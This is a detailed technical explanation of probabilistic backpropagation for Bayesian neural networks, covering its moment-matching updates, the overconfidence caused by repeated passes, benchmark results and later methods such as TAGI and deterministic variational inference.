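For the earlier network with 50 hidden units and 751 weights and biases, q has 1,506 parameters, about twice as many as an ordinary network of the same size.

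PBP starts from a flat q, with every $v_w$ infinite, and multiplies in the factors of the exact posterior one at a time. The two gamma priors come first. They have the same form as q, so this step is exact. The prior factors $\mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \lambda^{-1})$, one for each weight, come next. Because λ is uncertain, PBP averages each factor over the gamma distribution of λ, which gives a Student's t distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It then replaces this distribution with the Gaussian of the same variance, $\beta^\lambda/(\alpha^\lambda - 1) = 6/5$, so every weight starts with mean 0 and variance 1.2. The N likelihood factors come last and require the two sweeps.

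### The forward pass

Suppose the outputs of one layer have means $m_z$ and variances $v_z$. Since q treats the weights as independent, the input to a unit in the next layer has

$$m_a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_j m_{w_j} m_{z_j}, \qquad v_a = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j \big(m_{w_j}^2 v_{z_j} + v_{w_j} m_{z_j}^2 + v_{w_j} v_{z_j}\big).$$

The first term of the variance comes from uncertainty about the incoming value, the second from uncertainty about the weight, and the third from both together. In the first layer only the second term remains, because the features are known. For example, if a hidden output with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341 passes through a weight with mean 0.5 and variance 1, its contribution before the division by n has mean 0.199 and variance 0.085 + 0.159 + 0.341 = 0.585.

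The ReLU then sets the negative part of the distribution to zero. If its input is Gaussian, its output is a mixture of a spike at zero and the positive part of the Gaussian, and the mean and variance of this mixture have exact formulas. With φ and Φ for the standard Gaussian density and cumulative distribution, let

$$t = \frac{m_a}{\sqrt{v_a}}, \qquad r = \frac{\varphi(t)}{\Phi(t)}, \qquad m' = m_a + \sqrt{v_a}\, r.$$

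Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that the unit is active, and $m'$ is the mean of its input when it is. The output has

$$m_z = \Phi(t)\, m', \qquad v_z = m_z\, m'\, \Phi(-t) + \Phi(t)\, v_a \big(1 - r(r + t)\big).$$

For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, t is 0 and r is 0.798, so $m'$ is also 0.798. The output mean is half of that, 0.399. The two terms of the variance are 0.159 and 0.182, which add up to 0.341. Inputs further from zero pass through almost unchanged or almost vanish:

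| Input mean | Input variance | Output mean | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.341 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.008 | 0.960 |

PBP treats the output as a Gaussian with these moments and repeats both steps for each layer. In the 751-weight network with starting variances of 1.2, a typical standardised input gives each hidden unit an input variance of 1.2 and the network an output variance of 0.73. With 100 hidden units instead of 50, the output variance is 0.72, so dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps it nearly the same in the wider network. Each layer requires three matrix–vector products, where an ordinary network needs one.

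This forward pass is also useful without the rest of PBP. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same kind of moment matching to networks trained by variational inference. Prediction then takes one deterministic pass instead of the usual repeated passes with sampled weights, which matters on small embedded devices.

### The approximate normaliser

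The forward pass ends with a mean $m_f$ and a variance $v_f$ for the network's output. PBP needs them to compute Z, the probability density that the current q gives to the observed target:

$$Z = \int \mathcal{N}\big(y_n \mid f(x_n; W), \gamma^{-1}\big)\, q(W, \gamma, \lambda)\, dW\, d\gamma\, d\lambda \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\Big(y_n \,\Big|\, m_f,\; \frac{\beta^\gamma}{\alpha^\gamma - 1} + v_f\Big).$$

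Two approximations turn the integral into this formula. The first treats the network's output as Gaussian. The second again replaces a Student's t distribution, which here comes from uncertainty about the noise precision, with a Gaussian of the same variance. The resulting variance has one term for the noise and one for uncertainty about the function. PBP uses the same formula for new inputs, so it predicts a single Gaussian for each test case.

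### The backward pass and the two updates

Write s for the total variance in the last formula. The gradients of log Z with respect to the output's mean and variance are

$$\delta^m = \frac{y_n - m_f}{s}, \qquad \delta^v = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\frac{(y_n - m_f)^2}{s^2} - \frac{1}{s}\Big].$$

The sign of $\delta^v$ shows whether the squared error was larger or smaller than the predicted variance. From here the chain rule works backwards through the formulas of the forward pass, as in ordinary backpropagation, except that every unit now has two gradients instead of one. Once a unit's $\delta^m$ and $\delta^v$ are known, the gradients for a weight on one of its incoming connections are

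$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial m_w} = \frac{\delta^m m_z}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{2\, \delta^v v_z m_w}{n}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial v_w} = \frac{\delta^v (m_z^2 + v_z)}{n}.$$

PBP then updates each weight by

$$m^{\text{new}} = m + v\, \frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial m}, \qquad v^{\text{new}} = v - v^2 \Big[\Big(\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial m}\Big)^2 - 2\, \frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial v}\Big].$$

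The formulas come from Minka (2001), in *A family of algorithms for approximate Bayesian inference*, who shows that they hold for any likelihood factor. The derivation is short. For a single weight, $Z = \int g(w)\, \mathcal{N}(w \mid m, v)\, dw$, where g is the likelihood as a function of that weight. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to m multiplies it by $(w - m)/v$, so

$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w] - m}{v},$$

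where the expectation is over the new, exact posterior of w. Rearranging gives the first update. Differentiating with respect to v gives $\mathbb{E}[(w-m)^2]$ in the same way, and subtracting the squared shift of the mean leaves the variance. The gradients therefore contain the exact moments, provided that Z is exact.

The update of the mean, unlike that of the variance, looks like a step of gradient ascent. Its learning rate is the variance v, so a weight that is still uncertain moves a long way, and one that many data points have constrained hardly moves.

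### One weight by hand

Take the smallest possible model, $f(x) = wx$, with a prior of N(0, 1) for w. The noise variance is 0.25 and known, and the only data point has input 1 and target 1. Then $m_f$ is 0, $v_f$ is 1 and s is 1.25. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial m} = \frac{1}{1.25} = 0.8, \qquad \frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\frac{1}{1.25^2} - \frac{1}{1.25}\Big] = -0.08.$$

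The updates give a mean of 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and a variance of 1 − (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly. The prior has precision 1 and the observation has precision 4, so the posterior has precision 5, or variance 0.2, and mean 4/5 = 0.8.

In this linear model the bracket in the variance update always equals 1/s, because the squared error cancels. The new variance therefore doesn't depend on the target, just as in a GP with a fixed kernel and noise level.

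Adding a ReLU between the weight and the target makes Z approximate. With the same prior and data, the model is $f(x) = \max(0, wx)$, and the forward pass gives $m_f = 0.399$ and $v_f = 0.341$. The gradients at the output are 1.017 for the mean and −0.329 for the variance. A small increase in the ReLU's input mean raises its output mean by 0.5 times as much and its output variance by 0.399 times as much. The gradient for the weight's mean is therefore 1.017 × 0.5 − 0.329 × 0.399 = 0.377, and a similar calculation gives a gradient of 0.091 for its variance. PBP's update gives the weight a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 1.04.

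The exact posterior of this model has a mean of 0.53 and a variance of 0.62. PBP moves the mean too little and slightly widens the distribution when it should narrow it. The forward pass computed the output's mean and variance correctly, so the whole error comes from treating the output as Gaussian when half of its probability is at exactly zero. A network with one hidden unit is the worst case for this approximation. The output of a wide network is a sum of many such terms, so its distribution is much closer to a Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

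### Learning the noise level

Each data point also updates the gamma distribution of the noise precision. PBP computes Z three times, with the shape parameter $\alpha$ at its current value, one higher and two higher. Call the results $Z$, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Multiplying a gamma density by γ gives another gamma density with a shape one higher, times α/β, so the moments after the update are

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma] = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\frac{Z_1}{Z}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\gamma^2] = \frac{\alpha(\alpha + 1)}{\beta^2}\,\frac{Z_2}{Z}.$$

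PBP uses the gamma distribution with this mean and variance. Minimising the KL divergence would instead require matching the averages of γ and log γ, which has no closed-form solution.

Suppose α and β are both 6, the network's output has mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is 1. PBP updates the shape α to 6.31 and the rate β to 6.16. If the function were known exactly, the whole error of 1 would be noise, and Bayes' rule would give 6.5 for both. PBP gains less information about the noise because uncertainty about the function may account for part of the error.

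### Why repeated passes make the network overconfident

One pass over the data is rarely enough to train a network, and Hernández-Lobato and Adams used 40 in their experiments. From the second pass on, PBP differs from expectation propagation (EP). EP removes each data point's earlier contribution before repeating the ADF update, so the update treats the point as if it had never been presented before (Raymond, Manoel and Opper, 2014, *Expectation Propagation*). PBP skips this removal, so each later pass counts the same data again as new evidence.

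In the one-weight example without the ReLU, a second visit to the same data point adds another 4 to the precision:

| Passes | Precision of w | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (prior) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (exact posterior) | 5 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
| 40 | 161 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

After forty passes the variance is 0.006 instead of 0.2, so the standard deviation is almost six times too small. This would be the correct posterior for forty separate observations with the same value. EP would divide out the observation's earlier contribution before each new pass, which returns it to N(0, 1), so it would arrive at a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2 every time. Repeated passes also make the gamma distribution for the noise precision too narrow.

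Probabilistic backpropagation skips the removal to save memory, because EP's factor for each data point contains a mean and a variance for every weight. Year Prediction MSD, the largest dataset in the 2015 experiments, has about 464,000 training points, and its network has 9,201 weights. The stored factors would take up 8.5 billion numbers, or 68 gigabytes in double precision, whereas q itself needs about 18,400 numbers. An earlier EP method for neural networks, by Jylänki and colleagues, kept several factors for each data point, which Hernández-Lobato and Adams considered infeasible on large datasets.

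They accept the underestimated variance because they designed PBP for large datasets, where computing time limits training to fewer than 100 passes. This argument is only partly convincing. In a linear model, K passes make the variance about K times too small once the data outweigh the prior, however many data points there are. A large dataset does help by making the uncertainty about the function small relative to the noise. With the single observation above, the exact predictive variance at input 1 is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, and forty passes reduce it to 0.256. With 1,000 observations at the same input, forty passes reduce it only from 0.2502 to 0.2500. That difference is negligible, but a large dataset gives no such protection far from the data, where uncertainty about the function makes up most of the error bar.

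A model with two weights shows the danger of treating weights as independent. Let $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with independent N(0, 1) priors and the same noise variance of 0.25, and let the only data point have both inputs equal to 1. This point provides information only about the sum of the weights, so in the exact posterior the sum has a variance of 0.22 and the difference keeps its prior variance of 2. PBP cannot represent this posterior, because the weights have a strong negative correlation and q treats them as independent.

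| | Variance of $w_1 + w_2$ | Variance of $w_1 - w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.22 | 2.00 |
| PBP, 1 pass | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| PBP, 2 passes | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| PBP, 5 passes | 0.21 | 0.21 |

After one pass, PBP is underconfident about the sum, which is the function's value at the training input. Further passes happen to correct this, and after five the variance of the sum is almost right. But by then the variance of the difference, which is the function's value at the input (1, −1), is nearly ten times too small, even though the model has no data about that value. So reasonable error bars near the training data are not evidence that PBP's error bars are reasonable elsewhere.

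*Stochastic Expectation Propagation* points out that repeated ADF passes eventually shrink the variance to zero, so the user has to stop early. It proposes storing one shared factor $f$ that represents the average effect of a data point. The approximate posterior for $N$ data points is then the prior times $f^N$, and the algorithm divides out one copy of $f$ before each update. This keeps the removal step, but memory use does not grow with $N$.

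### Full expectation propagation for the prior

Probabilistic backpropagation runs full expectation propagation on the prior factors, because there is only one per weight and each takes only four numbers to store. It refines these factors after every pass over the data.

Removing a Gaussian factor from q subtracts the factor's precision from q's precision. In the one-weight example after one pass, q is N(0.8, 0.2) and the prior factor is N(0, 1). The cavity has precision 5 − 1 = 4 and is N(1, 0.25), which contains only the information from the one observation.

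PBP learns the prior precision λ in this step, using the same gamma formulas as for the noise. When the factors first enter q, the weights have flat distributions, which provide no information about λ. Once the data have moved the weights, PBP infers a larger λ the closer they are to zero. λ controls how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero, so PBP learns a setting that users of ordinary backpropagation have to tune as weight decay. The gamma priors on λ and γ don't need refining because they were included exactly the first time.

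### The other approximations

In a network with one hidden layer, the features are known and q treats the weights as independent Gaussians, so the inputs to the hidden units are exactly Gaussian and independent of each other under q. The mean and variance of the network's output are therefore also exact, and only its Gaussian shape is an approximation.

With two or more hidden layers, the means and variances that PBP computes are no longer exact. Units in the second hidden layer receive the same uncertain outputs from the first, so their inputs are correlated. PBP ignores this correlation and passes on only a mean and variance for each unit. It also treats the inputs to the second layer as Gaussian, although they are sums of products of random weights and rectified values. The central limit theorem supports this approximation when the first layer is wide, but it does not make the units independent.

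Replacing Student's t with a Gaussian causes less trouble. The t distribution for the target has $2\alpha^\gamma$ degrees of freedom, which is 12 at the start and grows with every data point, and a t distribution with many degrees of freedom is almost Gaussian. On the Boston Housing data, Hernández-Lobato and Adams found that the resulting relative error in log Z was very small over the last 100 training updates, when PBP's estimate of the noise level already had little uncertainty.

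PBP is a form of ADF, so its results also depend on the order of the data. Minka compared several orders on his clutter problem and found that sorted data gave especially poor results, because the approximation narrows around one part of the range before it includes data from another. Anyone training a network with PBP on records sorted by date or price should therefore shuffle them first.

### Practical fixes

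Three details of the implementation keep the algorithm from failing:

- Random initial means. After the prior factors have entered q, every weight has mean 0, so all hidden units in a layer are identical. They would receive identical gradients and stay identical for ever. PBP therefore adds a small random number to each mean, with variance $1/(V+1)$ for the weights into a layer of V units. For 50 units this is a standard deviation of 0.14. The noise also steers training towards one of the many equivalent peaks that come from exchanging hidden units.
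- Undoing impossible updates. With an exact Z, the variance formula returns the variance of a real distribution, which cannot be negative. With an approximate Z it occasionally returns a negative number. PBP then cancels the update for the weights concerned and keeps their previous means and variances.
- A stable ReLU formula. When t is very negative, φ(t) and Φ(t) are both tiny. At t = −40 both are below $10^{-340}$, so a computer working in double precision rounds them to zero and cannot compute their ratio r, which is about 40.02. For t below −30, PBP uses the approximation $r \approx -t - 1/t + 2/t^3$ instead.

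Full EP can also produce negative variances, but there the cause is the removal step, which can subtract more precision than q has. When Minka forced the variances of the approximate factors to stay positive, his algorithm converged, but to inaccurate posteriors, because the restriction amounts to ignoring some of the data. PBP's rule also discards information, although Hernández-Lobato and Adams report that it rarely applies.

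### Expectation backpropagation, the closest predecessor

Before PBP, *Expectation Backpropagation* (Soudry, Hubara and Meir, 2014) derived a similar algorithm for two-class classification. It also sends probabilities forward and gradients back, but its hidden units output only the sign of their input, +1 or −1. Like PBP, it treats the weights as independent, relies on the central limit theorem to treat the inputs to each unit as Gaussian, and processes one data point at a time.

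The main difference is in the update. To save computation, Soudry and colleagues expand the log likelihood around the mean of each weight and keep only the first-order term. A data point then changes the log posterior of a weight by a linear function:

$$\log q^{\text{new}}(w) = \log q(w) + c\,w + \text{constant},$$

where c is the gradient from the backward pass. The log density of a Gaussian is quadratic in w. Adding a linear term moves the peak from m to m + vc but leaves the curvature, and hence the variance, unchanged. If PBP updated only the mean in the one-weight example, it would arrive at N(0.8, 1) instead of N(0.8, 0.2), and no amount of data would ever narrow the distribution.

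The linear term is enough for binary weights, because a weight that can only be +1 or −1 has a distribution with a single parameter. The term shifts the log odds between the two values by 2c. As the weight's mean approaches +1 or −1, its variance automatically falls to zero. Binary weights were a main aim of the work because they allow fast, energy-efficient chips. For continuous weights, Soudry and colleagues note that the algorithm is almost identical to ordinary backpropagation with a learning rate of 1, apart from a rescaling of each unit's input.

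They tested it on eight text-classification tasks with 120 hidden units. Networks with continuous weights, with predictions averaged over the approximate posterior, had lower error than networks trained with ordinary backpropagation on all eight tasks. Binary weights did even better on five and tied on one. The tests measured classification error, not the quality of the uncertainty, so they do not show whether the fixed variances did any harm.

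Hernández-Lobato and Adams list three advantages of PBP over expectation backpropagation: it handles continuous targets, updates the variances, and learns the prior precision λ instead of fixing it in advance. The variances act as learning rates for the means, so they also affect how well the means train. In PBP the steps become smaller as evidence accumulates, whereas in expectation backpropagation with continuous weights the steps keep their original scale.

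The success of such methods is still only partly explained. *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation* (2021) argues that the independence assumption cannot explain why expectation backpropagation works well, because the assumption does not hold in multilayer networks. It suggests that the method might instead find broad regions of weight space in which many settings fit the data well. The paper's own experiments with the algorithm used batches of ten examples because larger batches caused numerical problems.

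Research has since returned to fuller forms of EP. *Training of Spiking Neural Networks with Expectation-Propagation* (Yao, McLaughlin and Altmann, 2025) presents a method for training networks whose units communicate in pulses, with either discrete or continuous weights. The method processes data in batches, needs no gradients, and averages over the hidden layers' outputs as additional unknowns. Like EP in general, it is not guaranteed to converge, but in the paper's experiments it converged faster than gradient-based training.

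## How well probabilistic backpropagation works, and the methods built on it

In 2015, Hernández-Lobato and Adams tested PBP on ten regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning data. PBP had the lowest RMSE on six of them without any tuning. Its log likelihoods provide almost no evidence that its error bars are wider where its predictions are less accurate. A separate test, in which the model selected its own training data, provides better evidence on this point. Later methods each removed some of PBP's approximations. The largest network trained with any of these methods has 5.6 million parameters.

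### The 2015 experiments

The datasets range from 308 cases (yacht) to 515,345 (Year Prediction MSD). Every network had one hidden layer, with 100 units for the two largest datasets, protein and year, and 50 for the others. Hernández-Lobato and Adams compared probabilistic backpropagation with ordinary backpropagation and a 2011 variational method by Alex Graves, which estimates its objective from randomly sampled weights. All three methods made 40 passes over the training data and updated the network after every data point. The experiment was repeated on 20 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data, except for protein, which had five splits, and year, which had one.

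Both competing methods needed their learning rate and momentum tuned, and backpropagation also needed its weight decay tuned. For each split, an automatic search tried 30 combinations of these settings on held-out training data and then trained the network with the best one. PBP ran once per split, without a search. The running times below include the search time.

| Dataset | RMSE, variational | RMSE, backpropagation | RMSE, PBP | Log likelihood, variational | Log likelihood, PBP | Seconds, backpropagation | Seconds, PBP |
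|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 6.887 | 1.182 | 1.015 | −3.439 | −1.634 | 626 | 12 |
| Energy | 2.646 | 1.098 | 1.804 | −2.391 | −2.042 | 675 | 19 |
| Naval | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 3.734 | 3.731 | 2,351 | 220 |
| Protein | 4.842 | 4.539 | 4.732 | −2.992 | −2.973 | 4,831 | 485 |
| Year | 9.034 | 8.932 | 8.879 | −3.622 | −3.603 | 65,131 | 6,119 |

Backpropagation had a lower RMSE than PBP on energy, naval, protein and kin8nm (a simulated robot arm). The gap was large on energy and naval, so PBP's automatic settings can leave a network fitting the data much less well than the same architecture could. The paper's supplement gives backpropagation's RMSE on energy as 1.185 instead of 1.098, which is still lower than PBP's.

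PBP is faster only because it skips the search for good training settings. On the year data, ordinary backpropagation took 65,131 seconds for 31 training runs, or about 2,100 seconds each. A single PBP run took 6,119 seconds, nearly three times as long. A user who already knows good settings for backpropagation would therefore save no time with PBP.

### The scores against a constant error bar

The benchmark introduced earlier, −1.419 − ln(RMSE), is the best log likelihood that a Gaussian prediction with the same error bar for every point could reach. The table shows this benchmark for the published PBP results.

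| Dataset | PBP's RMSE | Reported log likelihood | Constant-bar benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8.879 | −3.603 | −3.603 | 0.000 |
| Protein | 4.732 | −2.973 | −2.973 | 0.000 |
| Power plant | 4.124 | −2.837 | −2.836 | −0.001 |
| Wine | 0.635 | −0.968 | −0.965 | −0.003 |
| Concrete | 5.667 | −3.161 | −3.154 | −0.007 |
| Kin8nm | 0.098 | 0.896 | 0.904 | −0.008 |
| Energy | 1.804 | −2.042 | −2.009 | −0.033 |
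| Boston | 3.014 | −2.574 | −2.522 | −0.052 |
| Yacht | 1.015 | −1.634 | −1.434 | −0.200 |

Naval is missing because its RMSE has only one significant digit, so the benchmark could be anywhere from 3.62 to 3.78, a range that includes PBP's score of 3.731.

No dataset in the table shows a gain from error bars that vary with the input. On the year, protein and power plant datasets, RMSE alone predicts the log likelihood to within about 0.001 nats. PBP's log likelihood on the year data is 0.019 nats higher than the variational method's, and the difference in RMSE accounts for 0.017 of that.

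We would expect this result from a model with a single noise level. On a large dataset, the noise makes up nearly all of the error bar near the training data, so the bar is almost constant however well PBP estimates the function's uncertainty. In principle, varying error bars could also match the benchmark if their gains and losses in log likelihood cancelled out. Either way, these log likelihoods are evidence about PBP's means and its overall noise level.

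On yacht, the shortfall of 0.2 nats suggests that the error bars are badly scaled. Error bars of constant width would lose that much if they were about 1.7 times the right width or about a third too narrow, and the two published numbers are consistent with either.

### Letting the model choose its data

In active learning, the model chooses which data point to label next, so good uncertainty estimates should help it learn faster. Hernández-Lobato and Adams used networks with ten hidden units and started from 20 labelled points. They kept 100 points for testing and put the rest, without their targets, in a pool. At each step, they added the point the model chose from the pool, with its target, to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. They measured the RMSE after nine additions and repeated the procedure 40 times.

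The selection rule picks the point expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior most, which is the same as maximising

$$H[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[y \mid x, W, \gamma, \lambda]\big].$$

Here H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The second term is the entropy of the noise, which is the same at every input in this model, so the rule picks the point with the largest predictive variance. The control picked points at random, and HMC with 500 posterior samples was the reference.

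| Dataset | PBP, random | PBP, active | HMC, random | HMC, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 5.388 | 4.058 | 4.644 | 3.211 |
| Boston | 6.716 | 5.480 | 5.750 | 5.156 |
| Energy | 3.743 | 3.399 | 3.246 | 3.118 |
| Power plant | 5.312 | 5.068 | 5.229 | 4.800 |
| Concrete | 12.417 | 11.894 | 10.564 | 11.484 |
| Wine | 0.945 | 0.809 | 0.740 | 0.749 |

On the yacht dataset, actively selecting data points cut PBP's error by 25% and HMC's by 31%. The reduction for PBP is more than three times its standard error. On most datasets, active selection helped little with an earlier expectation propagation method for neural networks or with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the best weights.

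The first four rows are good evidence that PBP ranks inputs usefully by uncertainty. The last two rows are harder to interpret, because active selection helped PBP but not HMC. If HMC is close to the true posterior, PBP's gains on concrete and wine must come from something other than an accurate posterior variance.

The test also checks only the ranking of PBP's function variances, so PBP would pick exactly the same points if those variances were all ten times too small. The test could therefore fail to detect the overconfidence that comes from repeated passes, which should be severe with 40 passes over 20 to 29 points.

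Hernández-Lobato and Adams also compared PBP with HMC on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. In plots of the predictions, PBP looked much closer to HMC than the variational method did. Their inputs were spread over the whole range from −4 to 4. In their 2019 test, Yao, Pan and colleagues instead left a gap in the middle of a similar curve and found that PBP was far too confident there.

### Networks with more hidden layers

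The supplement repeats the main experiment with up to four hidden layers and reports the RMSE of PBP and backpropagation.

| Dataset | PBP, 1 layer | PBP, 2 layers | PBP, 4 layers | Backpropagation, 2 layers | Backpropagation, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.014 | 2.795 | 3.088 | 3.185 | 2.874 |
| Concrete | 5.667 | 5.241 | 5.956 | 5.396 | 5.530 |
| Energy | 1.804 | 0.903 | 1.176 | 0.676 | 0.667 |
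| Protein | 4.688 | 4.251 | 3.970 | 4.188 | 3.960 |
| Yacht | 1.015 | 0.848 | 1.711 | 1.542 | 1.265 |

A second hidden layer helped PBP on eight of the ten datasets and halved its error on the energy dataset. Going from two layers to four made PBP worse on eight of the ten, whereas backpropagation got worse on only two, concrete and year. A plausible cause is that the errors from ignoring correlations between units build up with depth. But 40 passes might also be too few for a deeper network, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

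### Correlated weights

Matrix-variate PBP drops the assumption that the weights are independent. *Learning Structured Weight Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Chen and Carin, 2017) gives each layer's weight matrix a Gaussian distribution with one covariance matrix for its rows and another for its columns. For a layer with 14 inputs (including the bias) and 50 units, these two matrices contain 1,380 distinct numbers, compared with 245,350 in an unrestricted covariance matrix for the layer's 700 weights.

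Their main idea is a change of coordinates that allows them to keep most of PBP. They write the weight matrix as

$$W = P\,B\,Q^\top,$$

where P and Q are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The entries of B are independent Gaussians, so PBP's updates apply to them directly. In the implementation, P and Q are single reflections, each defined by one vector that the algorithm also learns.

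The two-weight example from the previous section shows why this helps. PBP could not represent the correlated posterior over $w_1$ and $w_2$, but in the coordinates $b_1 = (w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b_2 = (w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the exact posterior has independent components with variances 0.11 and 1. If training found this reflection, PBP could represent the posterior exactly, and repeated passes would no longer shrink the uncertainty about the difference, though they would still shrink the uncertainty about the sum.

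Sun and colleagues report log likelihoods and RMSEs competitive with those of related Bayesian neural networks, and faster convergence. However, the computation per update grows with the cube of the layer width unless the user accepts a biased shortcut. The forward pass still carries only one mean and one variance per unit, and the method still counts the data again on every pass through the training set. They suggest small batches or stochastic expectation propagation as remedies.

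Louizos and Welling (2016), in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors*, had already used the same kind of distribution with variational inference. According to Sun and colleagues, that method predicts better than PBP but converges slowly.

### Counting each data point once

*Black-box α-divergence Minimization* (2015) addresses the repeated counting. It uses the single shared factor of stochastic expectation propagation, here written $\tilde f(w)$. Instead of updating the factor point by point, it maximises an explicit objective, which *Adversarial α-divergence Minimization for Bayesian Approximate Inference* (2019) writes as

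$$\mathcal{L} = \log Z_q - \log Z_p + \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{p(y_n \mid x_n, w)}{\tilde f(w)}\right)^{\!\alpha}\right],$$

where $Z_q$ and $Z_p$ are the normalising constants of the approximate posterior q and of the prior. Each likelihood appears once in the sum. An optimiser can therefore revisit a data point as often as it likes without treating it as new evidence. The expectation comes from sampled weights, so the method needs no special formulas for the ReLU and works with almost any model. In exchange, training is noisy again, and the log of an average over few samples is biased downwards.

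The number α selects the divergence. As α approaches 0, the objective becomes the variational lower bound, and at α = 1 it is approximately the objective of expectation propagation. According to *Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2016), which applies the method to networks with random inputs, q tends to cover the whole posterior when α is 1 or above and to fit one peak when α is 0 or below.

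*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) criticises the derivation as ad hoc. Separate factors can be justified as local divergence minimisation, but the shared factor that replaces them was introduced to save memory.

### Correlated units and varying noise

Deterministic variational inference keeps PBP's idea of computing means and variances layer by layer but uses them to evaluate the variational lower bound. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, also carry the covariances between units forward. For two different units i and k in the same layer, with independent weights, the covariance of their inputs is

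$$\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_k) = \sum_{j,l} m_{ji}\, \mathrm{Cov}(h_j, h_l)\, m_{lk},$$

where $h_j$ are the outputs of the layer below and $m_{ji}$ the mean weights.

PBP sets this covariance to zero. Suppose two units copy the same uncertain value, which has variance 0.341, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but PBP would give it a variance of 0.682. If the next layer added them instead, the true variance would be 1.364, and PBP would again give 0.682.

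The method also processes data in batches and sets a separate prior variance for each layer with a closed formula. It adds a second output, $\ell$, to the network and sets the noise variance to $e^{\ell}$, so the noise level can depend on the input. Wu and colleagues tested versions with constant and varying noise on 20 random splits, using the same layer sizes as the 2015 experiments. The table compares their log likelihoods with PBP's.

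| Dataset | PBP | Deterministic VI, constant noise | Deterministic VI, varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −2.57 | −2.58 | −2.41 |
| Concrete | −3.16 | −3.23 | −3.06 |
| Energy | −2.04 | −2.09 | −1.01 |
| Naval | 3.73 | 5.84 | 6.29 |
| Protein | −2.97 | −2.94 | −2.85 |
| Yacht | −1.63 | −1.41 | −0.47 |

With constant noise, the new inference method does no better than PBP on Boston, concrete and energy. Letting the noise vary then adds about one nat on energy and yacht. On these datasets, PBP's single noise level hurt its results more than its approximate posterior did.

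Naval is the exception, gaining 2.1 nats even with constant noise. By the constant-bar formula, a score of 5.84 requires an RMSE of about 0.0007, against PBP's 0.006, so most of this gain comes from more accurate mean predictions. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because PBP stopped after 40 passes while Wu and colleagues trained to convergence.

A version without the covariances, which needs less computation, scored almost as well, for example −2.42 instead of −2.41 on Boston. But these networks have only one hidden layer, whose units are already independent under q, so this version ignores only the covariance between the two outputs. The result therefore does not show that ignoring covariances is harmless in deeper networks.

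Wu and colleagues tested the Gaussian approximation in deeper networks. With five layers of 125 or 25 units, the output distribution matched one computed from 20,000 samples, but with five units per layer the match was poor. PBP also treats the inputs to each unit as Gaussian, so it may also be inaccurate in very narrow deep networks.

### Kalman-type updates

PBP computes its updates from gradients of log Z. Another family of methods uses the rule of the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for revising Gaussian estimates after a measurement. If c is the covariance between a weight and the network's output, and s is the total predictive variance, the rule is

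$$m^{\text{new}} = m + \frac{c}{s}\,(y - m_f), \qquad v^{\text{new}} = v - \frac{c^2}{s}.$$

The new variance can never exceed the old one, and it does not depend on the target.

Tractable approximate Gaussian inference (TAGI) applies this idea one layer at a time, from the output back to the input (Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri, 2020, *Tractable Approximate Gaussian Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*). TAGI makes two approximations (*Analytically Tractable Hidden-States Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2021). It treats the product of a Gaussian weight and a Gaussian hidden unit as Gaussian, and it replaces the activation function with its tangent line at the unit's mean.

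The second approximation is cruder than PBP's exact ReLU formulas. For an input with mean 2 and variance 1, the line gives an output variance of 1, close to the correct 0.960. With the same input variance, the line still gives almost 1 for a mean just above zero and gives 0 for a mean just below it, although the correct value near zero is about 0.34.

The computation TAGI needs grows only linearly with the number of weights. Goulet and colleagues report that it matches gradient-trained methods with the same architecture on regression and classification benchmarks. These results make TAGI an alternative way to train such networks, but they are not evidence that its error bars are better than PBP's.

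Kalman Bayesian neural networks use a better line, the one that best fits the activation function on average under the current distribution. The table shows its effect in the one-weight ReLU model from the previous section, with a second possible target of −1 added. Each cell gives the mean and variance of w after the update.

| Target | Exact posterior | PBP | Kalman-type, best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|
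| 1 | 0.53, 0.62 | 0.38, 1.04 | 0.51, 0.58 |
| −1 | −0.66, 0.43 | −0.40, 1.23 | −1.18, 0.58 |

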